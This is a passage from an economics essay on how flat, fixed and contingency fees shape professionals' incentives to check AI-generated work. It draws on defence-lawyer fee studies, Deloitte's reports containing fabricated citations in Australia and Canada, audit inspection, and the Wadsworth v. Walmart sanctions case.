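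The effect of flat fees varied. Male lawyers cut their reported hours by 14%, while female lawyers' hours barely changed. Convictions on the most serious original charge rose by 23% for minority defendants and 12% for white defendants. When nobody can see whether a lawyer has checked AI-generated work, the lawyer has at least as much freedom to work harder for some clients than for others.

South Carolina's experience looks quite different. In November 2012 the state stopped paying private lawyers $40 to $75 an hour and began paying them $900 a case, about $100 more than the old average. Schwall's *A Study of How Different Incentive Systems Can Impact Criminal Defense* (2017) found that reported hours fell by 48%, after allowing for the lawyer, the county and the charge. Lawyers were about 25% less likely to go to court, and those who went spent about 30% less time there. Yet the study found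 no significant change in sentences, guilty pleas or reductions in charges.

Half the hours may have been padding or waste, but padding can't be the whole explanation. Time in court also fell, and a lawyer can't easily invent hours that a judge would have witnessed.

The outcome data are also weak. Schwall couldn't tell which private lawyers the state was paying and which had private clients, so he treated them all as if they had switched. If half were unaffected, an increase in guilty pleas as large as North Carolina's would appear in his data as about 2.4 points, within his margin of error. His results therefore can't settle whether the missing hours affected outcomes.

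### What carries over to checking AI

North Carolina set its flat fee to cover the hours lawyers had been working, but they worked less once it was in place. Similarly, a client who adds $150 to a flat fee to cover checking may still get an unchecked draft.

Checking may also be among the first tasks lawyers cut. In South Carolina, lawyers who worked under both systems reported 52% fewer hours outside court under the flat fee and 39% fewer in court. These are raw averages, and some of the missing out-of-court hours may never have been worked, but they fit the idea that lawyers protect the work other people can see. A defendant notices if the lawyer never visits and a judge notices a missing motion, but neither can tell whether the lawyer checked an AI summary.

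A flat-fee lawyer's incentive to check AI work also depends on whom an error would hurt. Suppose a lawyer uses AI to draft a motion and to summarise three hours of police video. An invented case in the motion could embarrass the lawyer in front of the judge, so even a selfish lawyer has some reason to look it up. If the summary leaves out the moment when an officer contradicts his own report, the client bears nearly all of the damage. If the client then pleads guilty, as in about 93% of North Carolina convictions, there is no trial at which somebody might play the video. A flat-fee lawyer could therefore check every citation but never check the summary against the video, which is the check that matters most to the client.

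On the other hand, AI gives flat-fee lawyers more time. Suppose it saves an hour on a typical North Carolina misdemeanour and a proper check takes half an hour. If the state doesn't cut the fee, the lawyer could check the work and still save half an hour for the same pay.

| How the lawyer works | Hours | Earnings per hour, $185 flat fee | Earnings per case, $55 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 3.3 | $56 | $182 |
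| With AI, checked | 2.8 | $66 | $154 |
| With AI, unchecked | 2.3 | $80 | $127 |

The flat-fee lawyer can check the AI's work and still earn more per hour than before. An hourly lawyer who does the same loses $28 on the case, unless other paid work fills the time. Flat fees therefore give lawyers a stronger reason to adopt AI, and a lawyer with some concern for clients could use part of the time saved to check its work. But the option in the last row pays even better, and its appeal depends on what else the lawyer could do with the half hour.

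A lawyer billing private clients at San Antonio's rate of $200 an hour could earn $100 in that half hour. In Philadelphia, lawyers could have used the time to take on more appointed cases. Sukhatme and Jenkins (2019) argue in *Pay to Play* that some appointed lawyers choose to overburden themselves to increase their profits. According to the Wren Collective, an advocacy group, California counties typically pay private firms a monthly or annual lump sum, however many cases they receive, and almost always let them take private clients too. Under such a contract, a firm can use any time that AI saves on appointed clients to do paid work for private ones. A limit on caseloads would make checking more likely only if it counted private cases as well.

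### AI drafts at a fixed price

A law firm that sells AI-drafted documents at a fixed price faces the same incentive on a larger scale. It also has to decide what share of them to check.

Suppose a firm sells 1,000 letters demanding payment of a debt, at $100 each. As in the earlier example, 5% contain a serious error and a check catches 80% of these. If each check takes a lawyer ten minutes and costs $50, checking every letter costs $50,000 and prevents 40 errors. That is worthwhile for the firm only if each error would cost it more than $1,250. If its terms limit the client's claim to a refund of the $100, and errors rarely lead to anything worse for the firm, it loses money by checking.

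Checking one letter in ten costs $5,000 and prevents four errors, so each prevented error still costs $1,250, and the other 46 of the 50 errors remain. Sampling is useful because it can alert the firm to a problem with the system. If the lawyer usually finds about four errors in 100 letters but finds twelve one month, the firm knows that something has gone wrong and can check the rest.

Clients can at least read the firm's terms. A firm that promises to cover the whole loss from its errors accepts something like the liability in credence-goods theory, and it would check every letter if a typical error cost its clients $2,000. The promise protects clients less against errors they never discover. A client who recovers $3,000 of a $5,000 debt may not realise that the letter left out the interest. Buyers can find out what the price includes by asking who reads the letters, what share they read,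 and who pays when one is wrong.

### What flat fees do better

The North Carolina legislature wanted spending on appointed lawyers to be lower and more predictable. A flat fee makes the cost of each case easier to predict, but it didn't reduce total spending, which is unsurprising because the state had set the fee to match average hours. Lee estimates that the six counties jailed about 211 more people a year, which would cost local governments roughly $600,000 a year if each spent a month in jail. Counties pay for the jails, so that cost wouldn't appear in the state's budget for lawyers.

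Flat fees prevent waste better than hourly pay does, because lawyers earn nothing more for extra hours, real or invented. If much of the work that disappeared in South Carolina was padded or unnecessary, taxpayers had been paying for many hours that did little for defendants.

Clients who hire lawyers repeatedly could reduce some of the neglect. When South Carolina changed its fee, it also stopped requiring nearly every lawyer in the state to take a turn and began hiring lawyers on one-year contracts, which it could decline to renew. Schwall suggests that the prospect of future cases may have offset the flat fee's incentive to neglect current ones. Defendants can't judge a lawyer's work from their one case, but the agency that hires the lawyer can compare results across many.

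That only works if the agency notices errors. In the earlier example, if the client discovers every error, a flat-fee lawyer has reason to check when at least $1,750 of future profit is at stake. If the agency discovers only one in five, that threshold rises to $8,750, which is nearly all the fees from ten South Carolina cases before the lawyer's costs. North Carolina could also remove lawyers from its lists for poor performance, but this didn't prevent the harm there. An agency that wanted its lawyers to check AI summaries of police video could have someone watch the video behind a sample of the summaries each year and consider the results when it renews contracts.

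Lee suggests studying fees that combine flat and hourly pay. North Carolina's pilot did this in a limited way by letting lawyers ask a judge for hourly pay when a case took an extraordinary amount of time, and they did so in about a tenth of cases. This option helps when a lawyer already knows that a case is difficult, but it is less useful for checking AI-generated work, because a lawyer has to check the work before anyone knows whether there is a problem.

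## Fixed prices in consulting and audit: the Deloitte reports

Consultants and auditors also tend to agree their price in advance, but their clients should be much better than criminal defendants at spotting poor work. In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte, one of the four largest accounting and consulting firms, for about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive. The firm's job was to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, the rules and software used to penalise welfare recipients who miss appointments or other obligations. The main task was to compare the software's code with the law and official policy. Deloitte delivered its final report on 4 July 2025, and seven weeks later a journalist asked the department why the report cited books that didn't exist.

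The published letters don't include the pricing formula, so Deloitte may have calculated the total from hourly rates. But the department paid in instalments, the last of them for a final report of professional quality. Once the parties had agreed the instalments, Deloitte would earn nothing more for an extra day of checking, so it had the same incentive as under a flat fee.

### What the academic found

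Accounting Times' *Deloitte AI debacle underscores need for government contract transparency* (2025) names the person who first noticed the errors as Chris Rudge, a welfare academic at the University of Sydney. He recognised the names of colleagues in the footnotes but not the works credited to them. His concerns reached the department through the *Australian Financial Review*, in an email that the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) later released:

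- Two books attributed to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford did not exist, as she confirmed herself.
- An article attributed to Carolyn Adams did not appear to exist either.
- An article by Terry Carney had the wrong title, and the journalist wrote that Deloitte had used it to support a position that Carney argues against.

A few days later the newspaper found more serious errors. Deloitte had quoted a judge in *Amato*, a leading case on "robo-debt", the government's unlawful scheme for raising welfare debts automatically. It attributed the quotation to paragraphs 25 and 26 of a court order that has no such paragraphs, misspelled the judge's name, and gave a case number that belonged to an unrelated migration dispute.

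A misquoted judgment matters in a report about whether a welfare system follows the law. An outsider with a library catalogue could find all of these errors without knowing anything about the software.

### Two checks by the client

The department had looked at the footnotes before publication. Emails in a second release by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) show that an official sent Deloitte a list of formatting problems on 1 July, three days before delivery. She had found about a dozen footnotes with broken web links and some missing or misplaced page numbers. The invented books and articles had no links, so checking links couldn't expose them. Under the timetable, the department then had one day to comment and Deloitte had one day to make corrections.

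After the journalist's questions, officials went through the report's 141 footnotes one by one and marked more than 40 entries for review. Many of the problems were small, such as a wrong year or a misspelled author. In other cases the official wrote "unable to locate" or "does not exist".

This second check had gaps too. The official marked one reference accurate even though its web address ended in repeated fragments of the department's domain name with "+2" attached, which look like leftovers from a chatbot's source links. Several other footnotes cited interviews that Deloitte had conducted for the review and kept on file. Officials marked those accurate as well but noted that the interviews were not public, which meant Rudge could not have looked them up.

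### How Deloitte explained it

In its first proposed press statement, on 22 August, Deloitte said that "a few titles did not fully match the corresponding sources". It was more candid in its letter of 2 September, released by the Department of Finance (2025). Staff had used two AI tools, one of them Deloitte's own, just before issuing the report. They asked for a summary of *Amato* to be shortened, and they pasted in the source list and draft citations and asked for them to be completed in the right style. A language model asked to complete a citation will often supply a missing title or page number even when it doesn't have the information to get it right.

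That explanation fits some of the errors better than others. Deloitte's replacement for the Carney article came from the same volume of the same journal, so a tool could well have garbled a real reference. Its suggested replacement for the Adams article differed in journal, year and subject. The original was supposedly about behaviour and social security, while the substitute is about the structure of Australia's information commissioner's office. If a formatting tool did corrupt a real source there, the substitute seems unlikely to have been that source.

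The letter also said that staff had reviewed the AI output, correcting some errors and missing others. Six weeks later, however, Deloitte's chief executive apologised, and Deloitte (2025) accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed on this occasion". Staff may have done a cursory review instead of the required one. Everyone on the team had received training in responsible AI use, including the importance of checking output against its sources.

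No document shows that the fixed price caused these errors. Like the law-firm associate who used AI for "wordsmithing", Deloitte's staff may not have expected AI to introduce false sources when tidying text.

### What Deloitte disclosed and corrected

The department had assessed and approved a ChatGPT-based tool, running on its own systems, to help analyse the code, but it did not know that AI had also been used for the citations. In September its deputy secretary, Tania Rishniw, complained that Deloitte had never told her department that AI had caused the errors, though it had told the Department of Finance, which manages the government's list of approved consultants.

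Deloitte supplied a corrected report on 26 September. RealKM's *Deloitte AI report* (2025), a copy of the *Australian Financial Review*'s coverage, quotes the new methodology disclosure, which describes the AI tool that the client had approved. Deloitte's own list of changes also mentions only that tool under the methodology. The explanation for the false citations was in correspondence that the public saw only through freedom of information requests.

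The other changes were to the footnotes, the reference list, the summary of *Amato*, and grammar and structure. Deloitte said none of them affected its findings or recommendations. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations described them as a small number of corrections to references and footnotes. It replaced the report again on 3 February 2026 "to address identified corrections", according to its *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) web page.

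### What the refund implies

Deloitte repaid the final instalment of A$97,587.11, about 22% of the price, after Rishniw asked for it back. The Australian Greens, Senator Barbara Pocock's party, called the refund "measly" in *Greens slam Deloitte's unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025). Whether it was too small to encourage checking depends on what the check would have cost.

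Suppose looking up each of the 141 footnotes takes ten minutes and staff time costs A$300 an hour. Checking them all would take 23.5 hours and cost A$7,050, less than 2% of the contract price. If the check would prevent a refund of A$97,587, it saves money on average when the chance of that refund is above about 7%. This is the chance that the draft contains serious errors, somebody notices them, and the client gets money back. A firm that estimates the chance at 5% would save A$7,050 by skipping the check and expect to lose A$4,879 in refunds.

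The refund is much too small to justify checking the analysis itself. If a second team spent 200 hours retesting a sample of the code review, at a cost of A$60,000, the check would pay only if the chance of a refund were above 61%. A check that took more than about 325 hours would cost more than the refund, so it wouldn't pay even if a refund were certain. If the whole A$440,000 had been at stake, the 200-hour check would have paid at any chance above about 14%.

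A flaw in the code review would also be far harder for an outsider to find, because they would need the code, the legal rules it was meant to follow and a reason to compare them again. Deloitte may well have done this part carefully, and nobody has shown that its conclusions were wrong. But Deloitte did not mention rerunning the code analysis in its list of corrections, so the lack of corrections to that analysis is weak evidence that it was sound. A purely self-interested firm on a fixed price would check the footnotes first and the interviews and code last, even though the department commissioned the review to learn about the code.

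Deloitte faced consequences beyond the refund. *Deloitte partner exits over AI error-riddled report* (2025), another copy of an *Australian Financial Review* article, reports that the responsible partner was leaving and that the Department of Finance had written to every agency that had engaged Deloitte in the past year to ask about the standard of the firm's work. The department also asked Deloitte how it knew that similar errors weren't "undetected elsewhere". The department's secretary believed that Deloitte had disciplined staff for failing to vet AI output.

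Future work is worth much more to Deloitte than one instalment. *Integrity in Procurement* (2026), a Department of Finance briefing for a Senate hearing, lists large consulting contracts active in late 2025. At least four were Deloitte's, worth A$26.8 million together. If the firm makes a 20% profit on such work, a 2% chance of losing a similar amount has an expected cost of about A$107,000, slightly more than the refund.

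It is unclear whether the government would stop hiring a supplier as large as Deloitte. The same briefing says the government suspended a research firm, McNair yellowSquares, from the approved list for about a year, although an independent report had blamed an employee who broke company policy. Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025) reports that the Department of Finance was reviewing Deloitte's place on the list in December. The briefing, prepared the next month, lists no breaches of the supplier code in three successive reports to the Senate, but those reports cover only contracts of A$2 million or more, so a breach on this smaller contract would not have appeared in them.

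### The same thing in Newfoundland

Pocock told senators in December 2025 that Deloitte faced a similar controversy in Canada. That November, *The Independent*, a news site in Newfoundland and Labrador, had reported at least four false citations in Deloitte's plan for the province's health workforce. The plan ran to more than 500 pages and cost almost C$1.6 million. Some of the citations credited real researchers with papers they hadn't written. Deloitte Canada replied that it stood by its recommendations and had used AI only to support a small number of citations, not to write the report.

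The plan had been public for about six months when people outside the contract again found the problem in the references. Footnotes are the part of a report that outsiders can check, so these two cases don't show that AI errors in consulting are mostly in footnotes. If staff had used AI to estimate how many nurses the province will need and the estimate was poor, the error might show up years later as a shortage with many other possible causes.

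Both firms argued that their conclusions did not depend on the citations. This may be true, since consultants can reach a sound recommendation and then look for literature to support it. But the client was presumably paying for the literature too, and can no longer judge by the number of footnotes how much research went into the recommendation.

### What governments now put in their contracts

In March 2025, before Deloitte delivered its report, Australia's Digital Transformation Agency published optional contract clauses for buyers on the use of AI. Australian Government Solicitor's *Legal update no327* gives the example of a consultant who uses AI to prepare presentations and reports. The clauses were not available for Deloitte's contract, which the government had signed three months earlier.

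Since November 2025 it has required companies on its two main panels, the lists of approved suppliers for consulting and temporary staff, to declare any planned use of AI when they quote for work. Oberon Review's *New AI plan for the APS sets out expectations for contractors* reports that further clauses would keep suppliers fully responsible for their work whether or not they used AI. By May 2026 the panel rules were in place, but the Department of Finance was still updating its general contract templates, according to its briefing on the *APS AI Plan* (2026).

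The new panel forms require the buyer to either ban AI or consent to its use. If the buyer consents, the supplier may use only AI systems the buyer has approved, must check the quality of their output, and must keep detailed records of their use, according to an email from the Department of Finance to suppliers. The UK Government's approach is looser. *PPN 017 Improving transparency of AI use in procurement* tells buyers they "may wish" to require a declaration where suppliers are likely to use AI in delivering a service.

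Approval and record-keeping would have helped in Deloitte's case, because the staff who fixed the citations used tools that the department hadn't approved for that purpose. The duty to check adds less, because Deloitte's own policy already required checking and the clause doesn't pay for the hours it takes. Records make checking easier to observe only if an official reads them, and in the laboratory markets, making a service observable was often not enough.

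None of these Australian summaries mentions a specific right to repayment for unchecked AI work. A firm that does not meet the supplier code may have to fix the problem, or may lose the contract or miss out on later ones. Repayment depends largely on how the buyer has divided the price. The Department of Finance's *Management Advisory Services Panel for the Whole of Australia Government User Guide* (July 2026) recommends milestone payments, allows fixed prices, and warns that excluding AI could raise costs and cause delays.

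The last milestone payment set the size of Deloitte's refund. A department that wants more protection could make that payment larger, or hold part of it back for a few months after publication. By the time the journalist wrote in August, the department had already paid and had to ask for its money back. If it had held back A$100,000 until the end of the year, Deloitte would have had to ask for the money instead. This would still not protect the department against errors discovered after the money was released.

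A buyer could also ask each bidder to price the checking separately and say what it covers, so that no firm wins the contract by leaving it out.

### Audit fees

Deloitte prepared its review solely for the Australian government and accepted "no duty of care" to anyone else in its *Targeted Compliance Framework Statement of Assurance* (2025), the shorter document that accompanied the report. An audit of a company's accounts, by contrast, mainly benefits people other than the client. The company chooses the auditor and pays a fee that they usually agree in advance. Investors rely on the result, but they can't negotiate the price or check the evidence, which is in the auditor's private files.

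Research on whether lower fees lead to worse audits is less conclusive than the North Carolina study of flat fees for defence lawyers. *Fee Pressure and Audit Quality* (Ettredge, Fuerherm and Li, 2014) compared what American companies paid their auditors with an estimate of what they would normally have paid. In 2008, during the recession, companies that paid less than expected were more likely to have published accounts containing misstatements. *Do Abnormally High Audit Fees Impair Audit Quality?* (Choi, Kim and Zang, 2010) found no significant link between unusually low fees and poor audit quality. However, companies that paid unusually high fees showed more signs of manipulated earnings, perhaps because their auditors didn't want to lose them as clients.

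Both studies compare companies that negotiated their own fees. A company in trouble may bargain harder and also keep worse accounts, which would produce the 2008 result even if its auditors worked just as hard. The studies also predate generative AI. They make it plausible that pushing fees down harms audits, but they don't show how much.

Companies can now cite AI as a reason to pay lower fees, and an audit firm was among the first to do so. The *Financial Times* reported in February 2026 that KPMG International had pressed its own auditor, Grant Thornton, to pass on the savings from AI. The fee fell 14%, from $416,000 to $357,000. At $300 an hour, the $59,000 difference would pay for nearly 200 hours. If AI saves Grant Thornton 200 hours but checking the AI's output takes 50, the lower fee doesn't cover those 50 hours.

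KPMG may have been overpaying. As with lawyers' flat fees, the auditor earns nothing extra for any single check, before or after a fee cut, but the cut gives it less to lose if the client leaves. A firm whose margin has shrunk will also look for hours to save, and those spent rereading AI output are easy to drop because the client won't notice.

In June 2025 the Financial Reporting Council, Britain's audit regulator, published a review of how the six largest audit firms approve automated tools, including those that use AI. It found that the firms generally did not formally monitor how the tools affected audit quality. They did count how often staff used the tools, partly to manage software licences, but a firm with only those figures can't tell whether the tools help its auditors catch more errors or cause them to miss some.

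Training records are a poor substitute for evidence that staff checked AI-generated work, because staff can cheat in the exams. Bloomberg Law reports that the senators who asked about Deloitte also heard about KPMG staff using AI to do so.

### How inspection changes the calculation

In the cases so far, a professional who skipped a check faced consequences only if the work contained an error and somebody found it. Audit regulators can penalise the missing check itself. For a selection of companies, inspectors check whether the evidence in the auditor's files supports the opinion, even if nobody has complained and the accounts turn out to be right.

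Suppose an auditor working for a fixed fee would have to spend $20,000 to check how an AI tool sorted a company's transactions. Suppose also that there is a 5% chance the tool has made a serious error, and that outsiders eventually discover one in ten such errors.

| | Chance that skipping the check leads to a penalty | Penalty needed to make checking pay |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders must find an error | 0.5% | $4 million |
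| Inspectors open one file in ten and notice 80% of missing checks | 8% | $250,000 |

To keep the sums simple, the table is based on a perfect check. Inspection cuts the necessary penalty to a sixteenth because an inspector can find a skipped check even when there is no error. If AI improves and the tool's error rate falls to 0.5%, the penalty in the first row rises to $40 million, while the penalty with inspection, in the second row, stays the same. At that error rate, the check may no longer be worth $20,000 to investors, in which case the inspector would be enforcing overtreatment.

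American inspectors often find that auditors have done too little work. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of companies listed in the United States, inspects the firms with the most listed clients every year and most others at least once every three years. In 39% of the audits it examined in 2024, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence for its opinion, compared with 46% the year before. The board looks for risky audits, so the rate among all audits is probably lower. Still, 39% is high for firms that know they may be inspected, which suggests that the penalties are too small, the inspections too rare, or the standards hard to meet.

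The best evidence that inspection improves audits comes from foreign companies listed in the United States, because some countries refused to let the American audit regulator, the PCAOB, inspect their auditors. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compared companies whose auditors the PCAOB could inspect with those whose auditors it could not. The auditors it could inspect were more likely to warn that a company might not survive and to report weaknesses in its financial controls. Both groups of companies had American investors, so inspections probably explain part of the difference, though the countries that refused access may have differed in other ways. The study did not involve AI.

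Inspectors mostly see what the auditor has written down, which could become a problem when AI also writes the file. Inventing a note that a manager compared 60 invoices with the ledger used to take some effort, but a language model can produce one in seconds, with plausible invoice numbers. To find out whether the comparison took place, an inspector would have to pull some of the invoices and check them against the ledger, much as Rudge went looking for his colleagues' books.

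## Contingency fees: injury lawyers and their share of the award

Unlike a lawyer on a flat fee, an injury lawyer on a contingency fee loses money when a mistake weakens the client's case. *The Economics of Plaintiff-Side Personal Injury Practice* (Hyman, Black and Silver, 2015) found that the most common fee among the 124 American injury firms it studied was a third of whatever the client recovered.

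Zamir and Ritov (2011), in *Notions of Fairness and Contingent Fees*, write that contingency fees encourage lawyers to win the case or settle it well, but also to avoid spending too much time on it. These incentives conflict when a lawyer has an AI draft to check, and which is stronger depends on how much money an error could cost.

### Large and small cases

In the earlier worked example, an uncaught error cost the client $10,000, and the contingency lawyer came out $63 ahead by checking. That result depends heavily on the size of the client's loss, *L*. With the other figures unchanged, a lawyer with a one-third share gains by checking only when 4% × (*L*/3 + $2,000) exceeds $150, which means *L* must be above $5,250. For the client's case as a whole, the check is worth its cost once *L* is above $3,750.

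| Client's loss from an uncaught error | Value of the check to the client's case | Flat-fee lawyer's gain | Contingency lawyer's gain | Does the contingency lawyer check, at a cost of $150? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | $80 | $80 | $107 | No, and the check isn't worth making |
| $5,000 | $200 | $80 | $147 | No, although the check is worth making |
| $10,000 | $400 | $80 | $213 | Yes |
| $100,000 | $4,000 | $80 | $1,413 | Yes |

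The flat-fee lawyer gains $80 from checking however much the client could lose, while the contingency lawyer's gain grows with the possible loss. With $100,000 at risk, the contingency lawyer would pay for a second check, because it costs $150 and is worth $283 to the lawyer. With $10,000 at risk, a second check protects only $80 for the client, less than it costs, so the contingency lawyer rightly skips it. An hourly lawyer could bill $250 for the second check in either case. A contingency lawyer also can't charge for a check that nobody made, because the fee doesn't depend on hours.

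The loss from an error is usually much smaller than the value of the case. If a false citation in a minor motion would lower a $100,000 award by 2%, only $2,000 is at risk, and a purely self-interested lawyer won't check the citation.

Contingency fees are especially useful for giving lawyers a reason to check for errors that would otherwise go undiscovered. Suppose an AI summary of the client's medical records leaves out an injury that would have added $30,000 to the settlement. A flat-fee lawyer has no financial reason to check the summary, since the client will never find out and the lawyer faces no penalty. A contingency lawyer would lose $10,000 in fees. At the same 4% chance of catching such an error, checking is worth an average of $400 to the contingency lawyer, well above its $150 cost.

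These errors probably matter more in injury work than invented citations do. Helland et al.'s *Contingent Fee Litigation in New York City* found that 84% of the cases it studied from 2004 to 2013 settled, and very few ended because a judge granted a motion to decide them without a trial. Settlement amounts depend heavily on the medical evidence, so a lawyer who cares only about the fee might check the medical summary carefully and the citations hardly at all.

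### Firms with many small cases

A lawyer who handled as many as 200 cases a year told the political scientist Herbert Kritzer that perhaps a dozen of them brought in two-thirds of his fees. The average fee in those dozen cases would then be about 31 times the average in the rest. Hyman and colleagues also found that occasional "blockbuster" cases accounted for an overwhelming share of fees. If an error would cost each client the same fraction of the award, such a lawyer has far more reason to check the dozen large cases than the other 188.

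A lawyer in a busy practice could also spend the half hour of checking on another case. If that work would earn $250, the lawyer gains by checking only when the client's loss would exceed $12,750, instead of $5,250.

A firm with hundreds of similar cases can use the same legal argument in many of them, so it can check the citations once and spread the cost across those cases. It has good reason to check, because an error would be repeated in each one. Medical records differ for every client, so the firm has to check each summary separately. A high-volume firm's standard documents may therefore be reliable even if its summaries of individual injuries are not.

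The lawyer's share can also be smaller than a third. Hyman and colleagues found that firms often reduce or waive their fee when a client recovers little. A lawyer who expects to waive the fee gains nothing from a larger award. Sixteen states cap contingency fees in injury or workers' compensation cases. In the worked example, with $10,000 at risk, the lawyer stops checking if the share falls below 17.5%.

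### How many hours lawyers worked

The best-known measurements of how contingency fees affect effort long predate generative AI. In *The Impact of Fee Arrangement on Lawyer Effort*, Kritzer, Felstiner and colleagues (1985) compared 371 lawyers on hourly fees with 267 on contingency fees. They randomly sampled cases from twelve state and federal courts and interviewed the lawyers about two years after the cases closed. They estimated how long each group would spend on the same case, controlling for 30 factors such as the money at stake, the case's complexity and the number of briefs the other side filed.

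| Type of case | Hours, hourly-fee lawyer | Hours, contingency lawyer |
|---|---|---|
| Average hourly-fee case | 50.6 | 42.1 |
| Average contingency case | 47.9 | 50.7 |
| Average of all cases | 49.5 | 45.7 |

The difference in hours was statistically significant only in small cases. With $6,000 at stake (roughly $30,000 in today's money), contingency lawyers spent about 7 fewer hours than hourly lawyers, or nearly 22% less time. Small cases were common, since the median case in state courts involved about $4,500. In larger cases, contingency lawyers may have worked slightly longer than hourly lawyers.

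Simple economic theory predicts a gap between the lawyer's and the client's financial interests in cases of every size. Kritzer and colleagues give the example of a lawyer who can settle a case for $6,000 after 20 hours, or spend another 40 hours on a trial and double the award. With a one-third share, the lawyer earns $100 an hour by settling but only $50 for each additional hour spent on the trial. A lawyer with other work at $100 an hour will settle, although a trial would bring the client another $4,000.

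The theory may fail in large cases because lawyers care about more than money, or because the clients who pay by the hour, mostly organisations, limit what their lawyers spend. The study may also have missed a gap, since its estimates are less precise for large cases.

The lawyers rated, on a three-point scale, how likely they were to spend extra time on marginal improvements to legal documents. Each step up the scale went with about 7 more hours on a case among hourly lawyers, but made no difference among contingency lawyers. Raising the stakes from $10,000 to $40,000 added about 31 hours to contingency lawyers' work, compared with 23 for hourly lawyers. A contingency lawyer who works this way would look up a citation when it might affect the award, but not just for the sake of a clean brief.

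An important weakness of the comparison is that contingency lawyers almost always represent plaintiffs, while 71% of the hourly lawyers represented defendants. Hourly lawyers for plaintiffs behaved in a way that fell between contingency lawyers and hourly lawyers for defendants, so the fee probably explains only part of the difference. Kritzer and colleagues also found no relationship between how long contingency lawyers worked and how well their clients did. In North Carolina, by contrast, clients did worse when flat fees reduced their lawyers' hours.

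### Choosing cases and settling them

Contingency lawyers also have to decide which cases to take. *Contingency Fees, Settlement Delay, and Low-Quality Litigation* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2003) compared American states in 1992 and followed malpractice claims in Florida before and after the state limited contingency fees. It found that hourly fees led to more low-quality lawsuits and slower settlements.

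The result on case quality makes sense because a contingency lawyer who takes a hopeless case works for nothing. One firm that Hyman and colleagues examined screened potential cases in several stages, beginning with the first phone call. In the economics of credence goods, this screening is a costly diagnosis that the client can't observe, and the contingency fee gives the lawyer a reason to do it. But the lawyer wants profitable cases and may turn away a client whose claim is strong but small.

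Faster settlement is harder to interpret, because it could mean that contingency lawyers waste less time or that they give up too early. Calandrillo et al. (2024) argue that contingency fees lead lawyers to settle cases that their clients would do better to take to trial, and recommend a hybrid fee that also rewards the lawyer's work. In New York, though, Helland et al. found that the average recovery was almost the same in cases that settled and cases that went on to a decision. That is weak evidence either way, because cases that settle may differ from those that don't.

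Watanabe used medical malpractice disputes to estimate how far lawyers follow their own interests. In Watanabe's model, self-interested lawyers drop cases earlier and more often than lawyers who put the client first. The timing of dropped cases implied that lawyers acted almost entirely in their own interest. This result is bleaker than Kritzer and colleagues' finding on hours, and it depends on the model being right about why lawyers drop cases. Watanabe also found that limiting contingency fees would leave lawyers and clients worse off overall, which fits the worked example, where a smaller share means less checking.

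An injury firm that saves time with AI will probably keep the savings. Engstrom and Holland Stergar (2026), in *Competition and Contingency Fees*, argue that contingency fees are not price competitive. They find that the percentages vary little over time or with the lawyer's quality, and that lawyers don't share savings with their clients. Contingency lawyers therefore face less pressure than flat-fee lawyers to cut their price until it no longer covers checking. But if careful and careless lawyers charge the same third, clients can't tell from the price which lawyers check AI-generated work.

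### *Wadsworth v. Walmart*

Stephanie and Matthew Wadsworth sued Walmart and the manufacturer Jetson Electric Bikes in Wyoming over an allegedly defective hoverboard (Law360, *Injury Attys Admit 'Embarrassment' Of AI-Hallucinated Cites*, 2025). Two of their lawyers worked for Morgan & Morgan, a plaintiffs' firm and the 42nd largest law firm in the United States by headcount (LawNext, *Federal Judge Sanctions Morgan & Morgan Attorneys for AI-Generated Fake Cases*, 2025). The court's order doesn't mention the fee. The Wadsworths probably had a contingency arrangement, which is usual in injury cases, and the firm's Business Trial Group advertises its "Contingency-Fee Lawyers".

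Before the trial, the Wadsworths' lawyers asked the judge to keep certain material from the jury, including the suggestion that a discarded cigarette had started a fire. Rudwin Ayala, the lead lawyer, drafted the motions and uploaded them to MX2.law, apparently an AI platform the firm had built for its own use. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Wyoming's *Order on Sanctions and Other Disciplinary Action* (2025), he asked it to add federal case law from Wyoming, then to add more, and then to write a paragraph about the cigarette with supporting cases. He had never used AI this way. The lawyers filed the motions on 22 January 2025, citing nine cases, eight of which didn't exist.

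Two other lawyers' signatures were on the motions. T. Michael Morgan, Ayala's supervisor, had suggested objecting to the phrase "smoking shed". Taly Goody, the local lawyer, had sponsored Ayala and Morgan so they could appear in Wyoming. Morgan and Goody did not see the motions before they were filed and relied on Ayala's experience.

The defence lawyers pointed out the problem a week later, but the plaintiffs' lawyers apparently didn't discover their mistake until 6 February, when Judge Kelly Rankin ordered them to explain it. They withdrew the motions the next day, so their clients lost the chance to make those arguments with real authorities.

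Rankin fined Ayala $3,000 and removed him from the case, and he fined Morgan and Goody $1,000 each. He accepted that relying on an experienced colleague was understandable, but held that lawyers who sign a filing can't delegate their duty to look into the law behind it. Goody's role as local counsel didn't excuse her, whereas the local lawyer in the Delaware case was excused. Rankin also thought anyone who read the motions could have noticed something odd, because the invented citations had no page references and lacked the full dates their format required.

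Morgan (2025), in *Declaration of T. Michael Morgan in Response to Order to Show Cause*, wrote that Morgan & Morgan had trained its lawyers, including Ayala, when it introduced the tool in November 2024. After the judge's order, the firm warned all its lawyers about invented cases and offered to pay the defence's costs of responding. It also added a box that users must click at the start of each AI session to acknowledge the tool's limits and their own obligations. Rankin decided not to pursue the two law firms, partly because Morgan & Morgan had already taken these steps.

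The fee probably gave the firm good reason to check. Looking up nine cases at ten minutes each would have cost about $450 of a lawyer's time. Suppose losing the motions would have reduced the award by $50,000, and the firm's one-third share by $16,667. With the $5,000 in fines, the firm would have lost $21,667, so a check that caught 80% of errors would have paid for itself if the chance of an error was above about 2.6%.

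Ayala seems to have thought the chance was close to zero. Morgan wrote that Ayala "mistakenly thought it was fully capable of researching and drafting briefs". Ayala's other filings in the case appeared to cite real authorities, so he evidently knew how to find them. As with the lawyer who thought Irys had checked her citations, a larger share of the award wouldn't have led him to check the work if he saw no risk.

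The incentives are different for a lawyer who signs but has no share in the award. If a $1,000 fine is all that lawyer stands to lose, a full check costing $450 is worthwhile only when the chance of a fine is above 45%. A two-minute look at the format of the citations costs about $10, so it is worthwhile when the chance is above 1%. By Rankin's account, that quick look would have been enough to raise suspicion here.

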